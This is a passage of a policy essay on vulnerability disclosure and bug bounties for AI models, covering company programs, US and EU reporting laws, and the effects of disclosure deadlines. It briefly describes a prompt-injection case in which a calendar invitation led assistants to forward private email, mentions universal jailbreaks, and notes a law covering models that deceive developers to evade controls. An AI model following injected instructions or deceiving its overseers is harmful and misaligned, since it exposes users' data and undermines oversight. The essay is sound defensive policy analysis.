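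| Google DeepMind | Attacks and abuse involving Google's AI products, with a list of exclusions | $20,000 |
| Meta | Privacy and security issues only | $30,000 |
| xAI | None; the rules exclude model behavior | $20,000, for ordinary vulnerabilities |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No public program found | None |

The four companies in this group that signed the White House commitments all had a bounty that included an AI system in some form, so they were keeping the literal wording of the promise. But the rewards went mostly to two narrow kinds of report, biology jailbreaks and attacks on users' data or accounts. Someone who found that a chatbot gave worse medical advice to some patients than to others would have earned nothing under most of these rules.

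The index's entry for OpenAI omits the safety bounty the company opened in March 2026, so it understates what OpenAI accepts. The index's summary praises Meta for bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", but the detailed entry describes Meta AI's program as limited to privacy and security. The biology bounty for GPT-5.5 ran for only two months, and the White House text sets no minimum length for such programs.

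xAI did not sign the White House commitments, but its rules show how far the quality of handling can depend on the type of report. According to figures xAI published in 2025, it triaged security reports within about a day and resolved them within about three weeks. Barton-Cooper's email about a universal jailbreak got only an automated reply.

Companies can also withdraw voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached danger thresholds. Signers of the White House commitments intended to follow them until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, so it matters what the newer laws cover.

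### What the law requires companies to report

Several laws now require AI companies to report incidents, in which harm has occurred or nearly occurred. Coordinated disclosure instead deals mainly with vulnerabilities that someone has found but nobody has yet used or fixed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These incidents include theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in a single incident. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such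 behavior and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

Only that last case can arise before anyone is hurt. An unfixed jailbreak that produces weapon instructions is not reportable until someone uses the instructions to cause harm. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, but the same definition applies, so this does not make up for a company ignoring vulnerability reports.

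New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will give developers with over $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits of large developers, which no other state required when Illinois enacted it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor might check how a company handles outside reports if its safety framework mentions them, but a yearly audit is too slow to help with any particular flaw.

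All three state laws require large developers to publish, when they release a model, how much third-party evaluators were involved. These disclosures cover testers the company chose before release, but not outsiders who reported vulnerabilities afterwards.

One of two relevant EU laws, the AI Act, requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The act defines these as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A separate article sets a similar duty for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules for such systems. The AI Act is the only law discussed here that could apply to the biased hiring model,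 because unlawful discrimination can count as a serious incident.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to ordinary disclosure. Under the text adopted in 2024, reporting duties start on September 11, 2026. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72, whether or not it has a fix. The same two deadlines apply to severe security incidents. The maker must also tell affected users how they can protect themselves. The requirement to have a disclosure policy and a contact address for reports applies only from December 2027.

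| Law | Incidents that have happened | Unfixed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, if they meet the definition | No, except for some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, from 2027 | No general duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, from 2027, with audits from 2028 | No general duty |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if serious | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, if severe | Only those that attackers are exploiting |

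The Cyber Resilience Act covers products, including software that customers install and the remote services those products depend on. It generally does not cover services that people use only through a website. A coding agent that runs on a customer's computer is therefore probably covered, but the bank's rented model probably is not.

The researcher who used a calendar invitation to make AI assistants forward private email harmed nobody, so none of these laws requires the companies to tell anyone what she found. If thieves start using the trick against an assistant that customers have installed, its maker must report it in Europe within a day. The California law would still not apply, because stolen email falls well outside its definition of an incident. Data-breach laws might apply, but they concern the people whose data was taken and do not require a company to warn rivals with the same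 weakness.

The White House commitments still matter because none of these laws requires companies to pay for, or even accept, reports about their models' behavior. When the Future of Life Institute listed the rules relevant to each of its indicators, the only one it matched to bounties was the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which mentions them as one example of how to monitor a model after release. Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the White House commitments when the Biden administration's executive order on AI was rescinded. By the commitments' own terms, the signers should still be following the fourth one, though nobody is responsible for checking.

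### A review whose rules are secret

Since 2026 the US government has relied on a different kind of arrangement. On June 2, ten days before the recall of Claude Fable 5, President Trump signed an order that told agencies to create a voluntary review of powerful models before release. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) reports that agencies including CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) were to decide which models the review covers, and that the order also called for a clearinghouse for AI-related software vulnerabilities. Participating companies can give the government access for up to 30 days. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says the order rules out mandatory licensing.

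The White House finished the framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Only the participating companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and NVIDIA, know the details. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, noted that the government's evaluations are secret too, so the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". Democrats pressed the White House about the framework in October (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). A week later, Conner still could not say which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

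Some secrecy makes sense, such as for the questions in Anthropic's biology bounty, but that does not explain why the government withholds the list of covered models or the rules for handling what reviewers find.

Those handling rules matter most for disclosure. Suppose NSA reviewers discover a universal jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model. They might tell the developer, both companies, or neither, since the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones. For ordinary software, the government published its process in 2017 for deciding whether to tell a maker about a vulnerability or keep it for its own use. Outsiders cannot find out whether the framework contains an equivalent for models.

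The 2023 commitments were vague, but they were public. Jones could test whether a company replied to messages, and Wang and colleagues could break the text into indicators and debate the scores. No one outside the government and the participating companies can check the 2026 framework in these ways, so the public can't tell whether its reviews are more rigorous than anything the White House obtained in 2023.

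Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill on November 10 to make reviews mandatory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release and could generally deploy them only after carrying out its recommendations. As MeriTalk describes it, the bill covers what government reviewers find before release but not what outsiders report later.

The newest promises come from the administration's AI accord. Officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic on December 3, 2026, to set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will set up controls to keep its models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards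 for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date.

The White House's account of the meeting mentions no channel for outsiders to report flaws. Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord does have deadlines. In January anyone will be able to see whether the six companies announced their controls, but a company could hire its auditor and hold its board meeting without publishing the results of either.

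## Do disclosure programs and pledges change how companies behave?

Outsiders may soon learn that the six companies in the AI accord have formed their internal teams. They will find it harder to learn whether a team can get a flaw fixed. That depends on who is responsible for a report, who can check it, and whether either person can interrupt other work.

### What happens to a report inside a company

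Walshe and Simpson (2022), in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure programme effectiveness*, surveyed people who run disclosure programs for ordinary software. They emailed 950 organizations in 2021, received 39 complete answers and interviewed eight of the respondents. Many of the problems respondents described began after the security team accepted a report. In large organizations, it could take a long time to find the team that owned the faulty product. Some product teams then resisted fixing the flaw, or left minor flaws for months because they were busy with new features, and the finders lost patience. One respondent said junior engineers would patch a bug without noticing that the same mistake could occur elsewhere in the code. At another organization, some of the people doing triage had no security skills.

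Some respondents had found remedies. One got senior managers to agree that repairs would come before new features. Another required development teams to attend a quarterly meeting about recent security alerts, and a third hired a former security researcher to run the program.

A report about a model has to pass through more teams. Suppose the researcher who hid an instruction in a calendar invitation writes to one of the three AI companies whose assistants she tested. A triage worker reruns the attack, and the product team can remove the assistant's permission to forward mail, perhaps within days. The people who train the model may also need to add such attacks to the next training run, and they probably do not read the security inbox. The report may stall between these teams unless one named person is responsible for it until the public notice goes out.

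If the next model is due in two weeks and still follows the hidden instruction, someone needs the authority to delay it. NIST's profile for AI developers advises companies to decide in advance when they would stop using a model, which is easier than arguing about it just before a launch. The root-cause review should determine why a stranger's text could make the agent forward mail, which of the company's other agents have the same permission, and why pre-release tests missed the problem.

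A company can publish its response times so that finders can hold it to them. The IoT Security Foundation's *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* (2023) includes figures from 2020 on 338 makers of internet-connected devices. Only 64 had a disclosure policy and a formal way to report, and only four of those gave timelines for acknowledging and resolving reports. The figures are old and come from another industry, but they show that counting policies alone can miss how few companies commit to timelines.

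AI companies seem to be weak at getting reports to the right team. According to Longpre and colleagues, developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, which confuses the people who write to them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to draw attention to their findings, which a stranger with an equally serious jailbreak could not have done.

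OpenAI avoids one handover by having its safety and security staff triage reports together. Anthropic had a working classifier less than three weeks after receiving Amazon's report about Claude Fable 5, so the process can be quick. But Fable 5 was off the market at the time and the US government was waiting for the fix, so the staff probably didn't have to argue for priority. An ordinary report about a model that is selling well would be a better test of how quickly a company responds.

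### Does publication speed up repairs?

The best-known evidence comes from ordinary software in the early 2000s. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) used vulnerability records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to study how disclosure affected the time vendors took to patch. It estimated that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought a patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors fixed severe flaws faster, open-source projects patched faster than closed-source companies, and vendors responded more slowly when CERT/CC had not handled the case. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), also found that disclosure speeds up patches.

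Flaws were not randomly chosen for publication, so the comparison depends on its statistical adjustments. Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted the study's raw data for 2001 to 2003 and presented the curves as a challenge to the popular belief that publicity makes vendors fix flaws faster. But public and private flaws may have differed from the start. If finders reported the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixed those first, private flaws would be fixed sooner whatever the effect of publicity. Arora and colleagues included severity in their analysis, which removes part of this problem. A causal effect is therefore plausible, but its direction is more reliable than its estimated size.

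*Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of software makers and found that patching times depended on both rivals and makers in other markets that had the same flaw. The same may be true of AI developers who learn that a jailbreak also works on other developers' models.

An example with invented numbers shows why a publication date might matter to a company. A company learns privately of a flaw. It can fix the flaw in 30 days for $400,000 by pulling engineers off a new product, in 90 days for $200,000, or in a planned release on day 180 for $100,000. It expects to lose $500 a day while the flaw is secret and unfixed, because an attacker might find it, and $10,000 a day while the flaw is public and unfixed.

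| Repair finished (invented figures) | Total cost with no deadline | Total cost if the finder publishes on day 90 | Total cost if the finder publishes on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | $415,000 | $415,000 | $415,000 |
| Day 90 | $245,000 | $245,000 | $815,000 |
| Day 180 | $190,000 | $1,045,000 | $1,615,000 |

A company's cheapest choice is to wait until day 180 if there is no deadline, until day 90 under a 90-day deadline, and until day 30 under a 30-day deadline. In each case, the company finishes the fix on the last day before publication starts to harm it, and has no reason to finish sooner.

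If the company's customers lose another $3,000 a day until the repair, the combined cost is $730,000 with no deadline, $515,000 with a 90-day deadline and $505,000 with a 30-day one. With these figures, most of the savings come from having any deadline. A 30-day deadline could do harm if the company could not repair the flaw in time, since attackers would then know about it before customers had any protection.

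A disclosure deadline does not work if publication costs the company little. A jailbreak may hurt people who have never used the product, and the developer may not lose a single customer over it. Suppose the expected loss after publication is $1,000 a day instead of $10,000. With a 90-day deadline, waiting until day 180 costs $235,000, slightly less than the $245,000 for finishing by day 90. The company therefore waits, leaving the jailbreak public and unfixed for three months. For flaws like this, a deadline probably needs support from a law or a large customer.

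### Do bounties and pledges have an effect of their own?

Walshe and Simpson also asked whether reports had led to anything beyond individual repairs. Of the 38 organizations that answered, 22 said they had changed their security practices because of their program, most commonly in testing (13 organizations) and communication between teams (12). Of 39 respondents, 14 agreed that types of bug did not recur once found, and ten disagreed.

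Sixteen of the 22 organizations that paid bounties had changed their practices, compared with six of the 16 that ran only an unpaid program. This doesn't show that payment causes improvement, because a company that can afford bounties can usually also afford staff to act on the reports. Only 4% of the organizations contacted responded, and those that answer a long survey about disclosure probably care about it more than most.

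Economic theory can suggest why a bounty might change a company's decisions, but not how often it does. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models honest hackers and criminals racing to find the same severe flaws. In the model, a higher bounty draws more effort from honest hackers, so criminals find the flaws first less often. Where a bounty is workable, the company's expected profit rises.

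A drawback in the model is that a company with a bounty gains less from delaying a release to do more testing, so it releases earlier. Gal-Or and colleagues stress that this follows from the model's assumptions, and that in practice it depends on whether a company can process reports and ship safe fixes. They think bounties should complement a company's own testing. An AI company's customers could reasonably ask whether its bounty adds to testing before release or replaces some of it.

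The evidence on reputation comes closer to showing cause and effect. Gal-Or and colleagues describe a field quasi-experiment by Tang and Whinston (2020) in which publicly listing and ranking negligent organizations reduced their negligence. Organizations that were not on the list also improved. This supports having outsiders compare companies, as the Future of Life Institute does, more than it supports pledges, which list only the companies that volunteer.

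CISA has published links to announcements by companies that signed the Secure by Design pledge. Snowflake, a cloud data company, announced that by November 2025 it would block sign-ins that rely on a password alone. The deadline let customers check whether the company followed through. But cloud companies had good reasons to tighten sign-ins even without the pledge, so it's unclear from the announcement whether the pledge made a difference.

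A better test would compare signers with similar companies that did not sign, before and after May 2024, using a measure that neither group reports about itself, such as the completeness of CVE records. Even a gap that opened after 2024 might not mean that signing changed behavior, because companies that were already improving risked the least by signing.

### Reasons to promise and reasons to keep quiet

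A public promise can help a company's staff even if nobody outside enforces it. One of Walshe and Simpson's respondents needed "diplomacy" to convince colleagues that security was mandatory. A security manager in that position could point to a signed commitment when asking for triage staff or time on another team's schedule.

Promises also help buyers. SAFECode credited the US government's attestation form with giving agencies a consistent baseline, so they didn't have to use scarce expertise to write their own requirements. A bank choosing between AI companies could use a common statement about model flaws in the same way, if the wording were precise enough to compare.

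A company that honestly records its flaws can look careless. CERT/CC's *Why coordinate* notes that some makers fear the attention a long public list brings, and argues that a consistent, timely response is a better sign of a maker's security than the number of flaws. Recent counts support this view. According to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 update, started using Anthropic's Mythos model around April, and fixed 966 flaws in its September update. This increase does not mean that its products had become 12 times worse.

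The free data-transfer tool curl was on track for 30 CVE records before the middle of 2026. Yet its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The pressure* that the last high-severity one dated from October 2023. An AI company that published a record for every serious flaw in its agents would look worse than a rival that published none, unless buyers also asked how each company handled vulnerability reports.

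Companies also stay silent because they fear lawsuits, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect is why some reports go unanswered. At least one developer is clearly concerned about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favor of a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced models, then retreated after a public backlash. Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start.

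Ignoring a report does little to protect a company from liability, because the finder still has a copy of the email. In court, a company that received a warning and can't show that it acted would probably be worse off than one with a dated record of its repair. Fear of liability gives a company more reason to avoid looking for flaws, or to avoid opening a channel where strangers can report them, than to ignore the reports it receives.

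A company can also sign a pledge and then report only on the measures that suit it, as the Secure by Design pledge allows. Such a promise takes little effort, so a buyer doesn't learn much from it.

### The flood of reports in 2026

A company that invites vulnerability reports has to pay people to read them, and curl's experience shows how quickly that cost can rise. From April 2019, its bug bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. For years, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%, largely because people were submitting invalid reports written with AI. The team then had to read more than three times as many reports to find each real vulnerability.

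Stenberg ended the payments on January 31, 2026, and moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. The number of reports fell substantially. On March 1 he moved reporting back to HackerOne, still without payment, because GitHub emailed the full text of reports on unfixed flaws and gave the team no way to publish invalid reports. Around the same time the reports became much better. Soon more than one arrived each day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg spent almost all his working time on them.

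The better quality of reports is hard to attribute to the end of curl's bounty, because AI tools were improving rapidly at the same time. Payment also doesn't fully explain the earlier increase in reports. According to figures HackerOne gave Stenberg, reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed flat or declined slightly while curl's rose sharply.

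Other projects also went from getting bad reports to getting too many good ones. Infosecurity Magazine dates this change to spring 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders access to stronger models. Willy Tarreau, a developer quoted by Willison (2026), said the Linux kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. The OpenSSL team now receives roughly 70 messages a month. At an assumed three hours each, they would take about 210 hours, more than one person's full-time work.

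Junk AI-generated security reports are a much bigger problem for volunteer projects than for companies like Microsoft or Google, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026). But large companies have also closed or narrowed their reporting channels. Google stopped taking product reports in its open-source bounty on October 1, though it kept accepting reports about its software supply chain and promised an update in early 2027. Intel suspended a bounty that paid up to $100,000 per flaw, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program*, but has not confirmed that AI reports were the reason.

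Apple limited how many reports each researcher may submit and imposed a 30-day cooldown, though researchers can ask for a higher quota. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, the Italian startup Bynario used ChatGPT to find a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac, but could not report it because Apple had blocked further submissions. Bynario's chief executive estimated that the flaw would fetch $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. Apple has since contacted the company.

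Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, extended Gal-Or and colleagues' model to ask when restrictions on bug reporting help the company they are meant to protect. The recent rules they list include caps on new researchers, refundable deposits and mandatory working demonstrations. These all make reporting harder for honest researchers and place no burden on criminals. Some researchers leave, so criminals more often find vulnerabilities first, but the company has fewer reports to read.

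In one calculation, the restrictions cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to nine. If reading reports cost nothing, the company's total cost rose by about 9%. At a moderate reading cost, the total barely changed, and above that level the restrictions lowered it. The break-even reading cost was higher for companies with more to lose from a break-in. These costs have no direct equivalent in dollars, and the model assumes that a company leaves its bounty unchanged when the rules change. A company that kept adjusting the bounty never gained from the restrictions at the values Oyama and colleagues tried. Their model is still useful to a company like Apple, which has a great deal to lose and can afford to hire more reviewers.

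### Inviting reports about model behavior

AI companies should expect more reports about behavior than about code, because anyone with a chatbot account can get a strange answer and report it, whereas finding a flaw in curl used to take skill. A company that pays for single examples will receive many of them, as the judges at DEF CON did when they offered $50 for an interesting prompt.

Unlike curl's volunteers, a company that runs its own model can use software to replay each submitted prompt, as Cattell and colleagues proposed, and pass only the failures that recur to a person, with extra runs for serious claims such as stolen data. Automation is riskier at the repair stage. According to TechRadar, researchers at 1Password found that 49.3% of patches written by AI left at least one route open to attackers. A filter written by AI would need testing against new wordings before the company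 told the finder that the case was closed.

Demanding proof can backfire when producing it would be harmful. Oyama and colleagues mention that GitGuardian, a security company, reported leaked secret keys, but reviewers closed the cases without payment because they wanted a demonstration that would have required a real attack. Someone who finds a jailbreak for weapon instructions faces a similar problem, since the most convincing proof is a complete set of instructions. The company can instead ask for the method and a redacted answer, then run the full test itself.

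Caps on the number of reports should also allow exceptions for urgent ones. Otherwise, a researcher who has used up her quota on minor problems can't report a serious one, as happened to Bynario. An AI company could exempt reports that claim severe harm, penalize people who abuse the exemption, and accept referrals from a coordinator such as CERT/CC.

The evidence on paying for reports suggests keeping an unpaid channel open alongside any bounty. Oyama and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,800 program-months on HackerOne in which larger bounties had only a small effect on the number of reports, which suggests that many researchers have other motives. Stenberg, however, had acknowledged that lower rewards would put off some skilled professionals. Help Net Security expects some experienced researchers to move to invite-only bounties. If AI companies also move to invite-only bounties and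 close the open channel, they will shut out people who find a serious flaw by accident.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company receives 3,000 reports a month about its model's behavior and its software filters out 90% of them. If the remaining 300 take two hours each, reviewing them takes 600 hours a month, or about four full-time reviewers. The engineers who fix the flaws would cost more, but the company would have to fix them no matter who found them. A volunteer project may be unable to pay four reviewers, but a company that sells access to a leading model can, so the volume of reports is a weak reason for it to refuse them.
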